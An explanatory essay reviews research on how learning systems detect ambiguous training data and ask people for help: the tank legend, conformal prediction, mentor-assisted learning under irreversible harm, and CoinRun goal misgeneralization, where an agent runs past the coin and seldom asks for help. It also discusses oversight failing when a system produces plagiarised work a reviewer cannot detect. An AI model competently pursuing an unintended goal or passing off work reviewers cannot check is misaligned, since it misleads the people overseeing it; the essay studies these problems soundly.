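*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of an old machine learning story and concludes that it probably never happened. In the story, a neural network seems to learn to find enemy tanks hidden in a forest, until the researchers notice that every photograph with a tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph without one on a cloudy day. The network has only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The story most likely grew out of a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, asked at a conference in the 1960s. The difficulty it illustrates is real, because "tank" and "sunny day" fit such photographs equally well.

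Someone who noticed both ideas would ask which one the researchers meant, but a learner can ask plenty of questions without considering the second. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, all the tank photographs score above 70, and all the empty ones score below 40. A learner that has settled on brightness must still find the boundary between 40 and 70. It shows its user a plain grey image with a brightness of 55, and the user sees no tank and answers "no tank". The learner raises its estimate and tries 62.5. After five such answers, it has placed the boundary within one unit, just below 70, and it will still miss tanks under a cloudy sky. A single photograph of a tank on a cloudy day would have revealed the mistake, but a learner that considers only brightness has no reason to ask about one.

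*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses a version of the story to pose a research problem it calls inductive ambiguity identification. A system should detect when its training data leave the right answer open, and ask a person only then. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that would seem extreme in ordinary machine learning, such as no significant mistakes after a certain period.

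None of the existing tools that Taylor and colleagues review meets that standard. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps probabilities for several explanations, would give an uncertain prediction for a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day if it had a variable for how much the light matters, but choosing the right variables is difficult. KWIK learning would also flag the photograph if one of its hypotheses is correct. Taylor and colleagues consider conformal prediction insufficient because exchangeability is a strong assumption and 95% coverage is too low when even one error could be highly undesirable.

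They do credit conformal prediction with detecting ambiguity, since a predictor that gave single labels to ambiguous inputs would lose its calibration. But this works only if the calibration set includes ambiguous inputs with their correct labels. If it contains just sunny tanks and cloudy forests, a brightness classifier gets every example right, and it outputs {no tank} for a tank under clouds.

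### Looking for a second explanation

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method that searches for rival explanations of the training data. One example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The method trains one network with two or more heads, each of which must label the training photographs correctly. Training also pushes the heads' answers on unlabelled photographs from deployment towards statistical independence. The method then obtains labels for the photographs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head with the most correct answers.

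Independence works better than disagreement. Suppose the deployment photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, and camels on sand. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background agree on half of them, so one head's answer gives no information about the other's. If the second head instead reversed the first one's answers, the two would disagree on every photograph but still rely on the same feature.

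In tests where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly during training, this method did better with 4 labels from deployment than two retraining methods did with 128. But the search depends on the unlabelled photographs. If every deployment photograph showed a cow on grass or a camel on sand, the two explanations would predict the same label every time. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that such methods are highly sensitive to which unlabelled data they use and that adding more hypotheses does not fix this in practice.

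A related approach applies to goals. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot sorts the features of the task into three groups:

- Features that the demonstrations handled consistently, such as the distance to the laptop. The robot keeps what it has learned about these.
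- Relevant features that the demonstrations left open, such as the distance to people. The robot discards its estimates and starts again with no preference.
- Features that a language model judges irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot assumes that these matter very little.

The robot then shows the person two possible movements that differ mainly in the open features, explains what to pay attention to, and asks which is better. In simulations with few questions, starting from the sorted features gave results up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a study with human users, the sorting and the explanations each helped the robot learn what people wanted, and using both helped more.

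This comes close to what Taylor and colleagues asked for, but the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so it can't ask whether the cup drips on the carpet if that isn't on the list. And if the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot starts with a high probability that the feature doesn't matter.

### An intention in place of a label

Even a system that considers the right ideas needs correct answers for calibration. In a medical dataset, a laboratory test might confirm each diagnosis. For goals, the nearest equivalent is what people say they want, so the coverage guarantee applies to their statements, which may differ from what they want. Suppose the prediction sets contain the stated answer 95% of the time, and 4% of the stated answers are not what the person would want on reflection. The sets can then miss what people would want on reflection in up to 9%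 of cases (5% + 4%).

The second figure is hard to measure and can grow with the difficulty of the task. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. Plagiarism can be easier to commit than to detect, so a reader may approve a novel without realising it was copied from another book, and asking the reader more often would not help.

Perfect labels would not remove the problem either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training and differ only on new inputs, such as adversarial code that the engineer judges wrongly. Calibration on inputs like those in training gives the same result for both.

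The list of possible answers is also less reliable for goals than for labels. If it omits the intended goal, neither agreement among the other goals nor KnowNo's "not listed" option is sure to reveal the omission. *Ambiguity Detection*, a proposal on an online forum, avoids listing hypotheses by training a classifier to leave as much of the input space as possible in an "unknown" category. The proposal includes no experiments, and calculating the exact share of all possible images that a classifier places outside this category takes too much computation.

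### Answers that people dispute

Calibration can allow for several acceptable answers, as with the Coke and the Sprite, but disputed answers are harder to handle. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) points out that many datasets settle expert disagreements by majority vote, and that the conformal guarantee then covers the outcome of the vote.

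Suppose ten doctors diagnose skin conditions from photographs, agreeing on 80% of them and splitting six to four on the rest. A system that always outputs a set containing only the majority's diagnosis has 100% set coverage for the voted labels, but its set coverage for the opinion of a randomly chosen doctor is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. On a real dataset of skin conditions, Stutz and colleagues calibrated with voted labels for 72% set coverage, and the sets fell short of that by 10% on average against the experts' own annotations. They describe much of this disagreement as "irresolvable", meaning more opinions would probably not reduce it.

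To fix this, they keep the disagreement in the calibration data. They convert the experts' opinions into a probability for each diagnosis and draw labels at random with those probabilities. If a single doctor ranks eczema first and psoriasis second, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Drawing one label per photograph preserves the usual guarantee, but the result varies with the draw. Drawing several gives steadier results but weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% when α is 10%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the 1 − α guarantee by replacing *p*-values with e-values, another measure of statistical evidence, which can be averaged without this loss.

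The guarantee now concerns the labels that experts would give, which Stutz and colleagues call the best one can hope for when nobody observes the true condition. A patient still has a condition that the doctors are trying to identify, but there may be no fact about which action is correct when a robot is tidying a desk whose owner wants the mugs put away and a flatmate wants them left out. A prediction set with both actions includes what each person wants, but if the robot asks which action to take, the answer depends on who is in the room.

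*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) represents such disputes with a small collection of reward functions, each of which scores possible responses. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, 70% of the reward functions should score it higher. A system could treat these functions as interpretations and act only where they all agree, which with perfect calibration would mean only where the annotators are unanimous. This might suit two flatmates, but among thousands of people a single dissenter could block almost any action. How much dissent to override is a question of fairness, which cannot be settled with calibration data.

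### Actions that change later inputs

Taylor and colleagues also imagine an army that disguises its tanks after learning that the enemy has deployed a classifier. The inputs then depend on the system's own behaviour, so past photographs no longer represent future ones. This can also happen without an adversary. Once a robot reliably clears away apple cores, its owner may stop doing so, which changes the mix of objects on the desk.

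Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, work out when conformal prediction still works under such feedback. They assume that engineers keep retraining the system until it is stable, meaning that it is the best predictor for the data its own deployment produces. The prediction sets should then reach their target on those data. They measure the strength of the feedback with a number *L*. If two predictors differ by a distance *d*, the total variation distance between the data they produce is at most *L* × *d*.

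The main example is a bank that lends to applicants whose credit scores are above a threshold. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, and moving the threshold by 0.04 changes the decision for at most 10% of applicants. If receiving a loan changes a person's chance of repaying by 20 percentage points, the move changes the data by at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so *L* is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. If the bank calibrates with a threshold within 0.04 of the stable one, the prediction sets' coverage at the stable threshold is at most 2 percentage points below target.

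When *L* is below 1, the guarantee can be met with about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at *L* = 0.5, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. When *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the target in every case unless its sets contain all the labels.

The impossibility proof uses two worlds that look almost the same, and in both the outcome follows the forecast. If the bank predicts that half of its borrowers will repay, 50.1% do in the first world and 49.9% in the second. Repeated retraining pushes the forecast up to nearly 100% in the first world and down to nearly zero in the second. After this retraining, a useful prediction set would have to leave out one of the two outcomes, but the bank cannot tell which, because however much data it has, the difference between the worlds could be too small to detect.

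The value of *L* depends on how one measures the distance between two predictors. This is simple for thresholds on a fixed scale, but there is no agreed way to measure how different two household robots are, or how much a home changes in response to that difference. An engineer would therefore struggle to check whether a robot's *L* is on the safe side of 1.

### Irreversible errors

A guarantee about the average error rate suits tasks in which good decisions can make up for bad ones. A robot's owner can move a library book that the robot put on the wrong shelf, but the robot's later successes do not make up for shredding a birth certificate.

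Suppose each decision a system makes has an independent 1% chance of an irreversible error. Over 1,000 decisions, the system makes 10 such errors on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%.

| Error rate per decision | Expected errors in 1,000 decisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

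If the errors came in clusters, the chance of at least one could be lower, but the expected number would be the same. Keeping the chance of any error near 1% over 1,000 independent decisions requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. At that error level, split conformal prediction needs at least 99,999 calibration examples to set a cut-off. A direct test would need about 300,000 decisions without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is this low.

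*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds a theory around this problem. It uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash. At each step, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's score is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe at every step, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step.

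Limiting the product is much harder than limiting the average. Suppose the risk is 1/2 at the second step, 1/3 at the third, and so on. Over 1,000 steps, the average risk is about 0.65%, and it approaches zero as the agent continues. But the chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 999/1,000, or 1 in 1,000.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent that gradually stops asking its mentor for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. They also show that asking works if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The agent must also be able to transfer what it learns between similar situations, an assumption they call local generalization. Under this assumption, copying the mentor's action from another situation adds at most a constant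 times the distance between the two situations to the risk. With a constant of 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, for example, the added risk is at most 1 percentage point. The agent can then come as close as desired to the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe, while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also do useful work. They use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why such agents need help. An agent has two untried actions, and one leads to permanently high rewards while the other leads to permanently low ones. The agent can find out which is which only by risking one of them or by asking a mentor. Their agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent needs help less and less often, even if it never sees the same situation twice.

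However, progress can be extremely slow. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total shortfall over *T* steps grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). For *n* = 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 4 million times as many steps. Local generalization is also doubtful for some goals. Two receipts can look identical even though the owner needs only one of them for an expense claim, so what the robot learned from one can be wrong for the other.

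### CoinRun and the missing request for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether asking for help protects an agent that has learned the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards, just as "tank" and "sunny day" fit the same photographs. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in the test levels, the agent tended to jump over it and run to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

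To provide help, they trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the first agent's next action. The first agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none otherwise. Each experiment used 1,000 levels, and the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking because the burden of providing help varies so much between applications.

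The first group of methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. There were five versions, in which the agent asked for help when one of these signals crossed a threshold:

- the probability of its most likely action was low
- the raw score of that action was low
- the probability of the action it had picked was low
- the raw score of that action was low
- the probabilities were spread over many actions, as measured by entropy

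The researchers set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its top probability was lower than in 80% of training steps, which led it to ask about 20% of the time in the test levels. All five versions reached the coin more often than the agent did alone, even with very few requests, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

But most of the requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. This makes sense if the agent's goal was to go right. Its action probabilities reflected uncertainty about how to reach the wall, and a coin on the way didn't add any. A system that still considered both goals possible would have asked as soon as the goals required different actions.

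A second group of methods looked for unusual situations. Trinh and colleagues used Deep SVDD, a network that learns to place familiar inputs close together and treats distance from their centre as a sign of novelty. It did barely better than the action signals when applied to the raw screen image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features, although its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

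The researchers then tried having the agent ask the expert at random, with the same probability at every step. This did significantly better than the action signals and about as well as the novelty detector. They suspect that random requests worked because many came early in a level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than every other method. The table shows how often they handed control to the expert.

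| Controller's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| First agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller with the screen image learned to ask when the coin appeared. The other learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's features did not represent the coin, because the agent had never needed to detect it to earn rewards. If so, no threshold on those features could have produced a request at the right moment. The second controller's success shows that a controller can time its requests well without representing the goal, but its strategy would fail if the coins were elsewhere.

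#### Later experiments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. It tested 23 methods for deciding when the expert should be in control. No method was best in more than 3 environments, and asking for help at random with a well-chosen probability again worked surprisingly well. Action signals beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments. In 15 of the 19, controllers trained on the test tasks did better when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal information. The problem with internal signals is therefore not specific to CoinRun, although not all of these environments involve a misgeneralized goal.

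The researchers also found a way to choose a threshold before deployment without an expert. On training tasks, a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent stands in for the learner, and the fully trained agent stands in for the expert. The thresholds chosen this way were usually almost as good as those chosen with full knowledge of the test. However, the researchers had to exclude environments where this simulated setup was too unlike the real test, so the method is less dependable than the 19 results suggest.

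Better training can sometimes remove the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in a level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralization if training finds the best solution. In small grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more resistant to misgeneralization than ordinary training but did not always find that solution. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the intended goal by continuing to train in the test levels without rewards.

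A designer who knows that the coin's position matters can easily vary it. For other tasks, the designer must first predict which wrong goals an agent might learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether such prediction is possible, using agents from more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

### Whether abstention is still the best available rule

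Supporters of abstention can point out that its assumptions, such as exchangeability or a capable mentor, are explicit, so engineers can debate them and sometimes test them. A system that always acts on its best guess also depends on having considered the right goal, but nothing prompts its designers to check. It cannot learn that its guess was wrong until the harm has occurred. In CoinRun, even asking for help at random moments made the agent more successful.

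Critics can reply that the assumptions are least likely to hold where the stakes are highest, because new situations have no calibration examples and the most important goals are often disputed. When the assumptions fail, the system may act confidently, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Abstaining also requires someone who can answer in time. Plaut and colleagues imagine a doctor who oversees an AI surgeon and can take over, but a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour would overwhelm any such supervisor. A supervisor who is present may still be unable to judge the work, as in the case of the plagiarised novel. Taylor and colleagues want methods that keep working for systems much more capable than today's, but asking a person becomes less reliable if the work of such systems is harder for people to judge.

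The critics are right that a 95% guarantee for labels provides little assurance about goals. But most of their objections apply at least as strongly to a system that never asks, since it faces the same missing interpretations and disputed answers. The exception is the objection that waiting can cause harm. Abstaining is safe only when doing nothing is safe, and a car that stops in the middle of a motorway to ask for instructions may cause the accident it was trying to avoid.

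Designers can also rely less on the signal that triggers a question. A robot that puts every doubtful receipt in a drawer doesn't need an accurate estimate of its uncertainty, because the owner can still throw the receipt away. Keeping the receipt is acceptable under several interpretations, like stacking the notebook under the max-min rule. For irreversible actions, such as shredding, the designer can require confirmation however confident the robot is.
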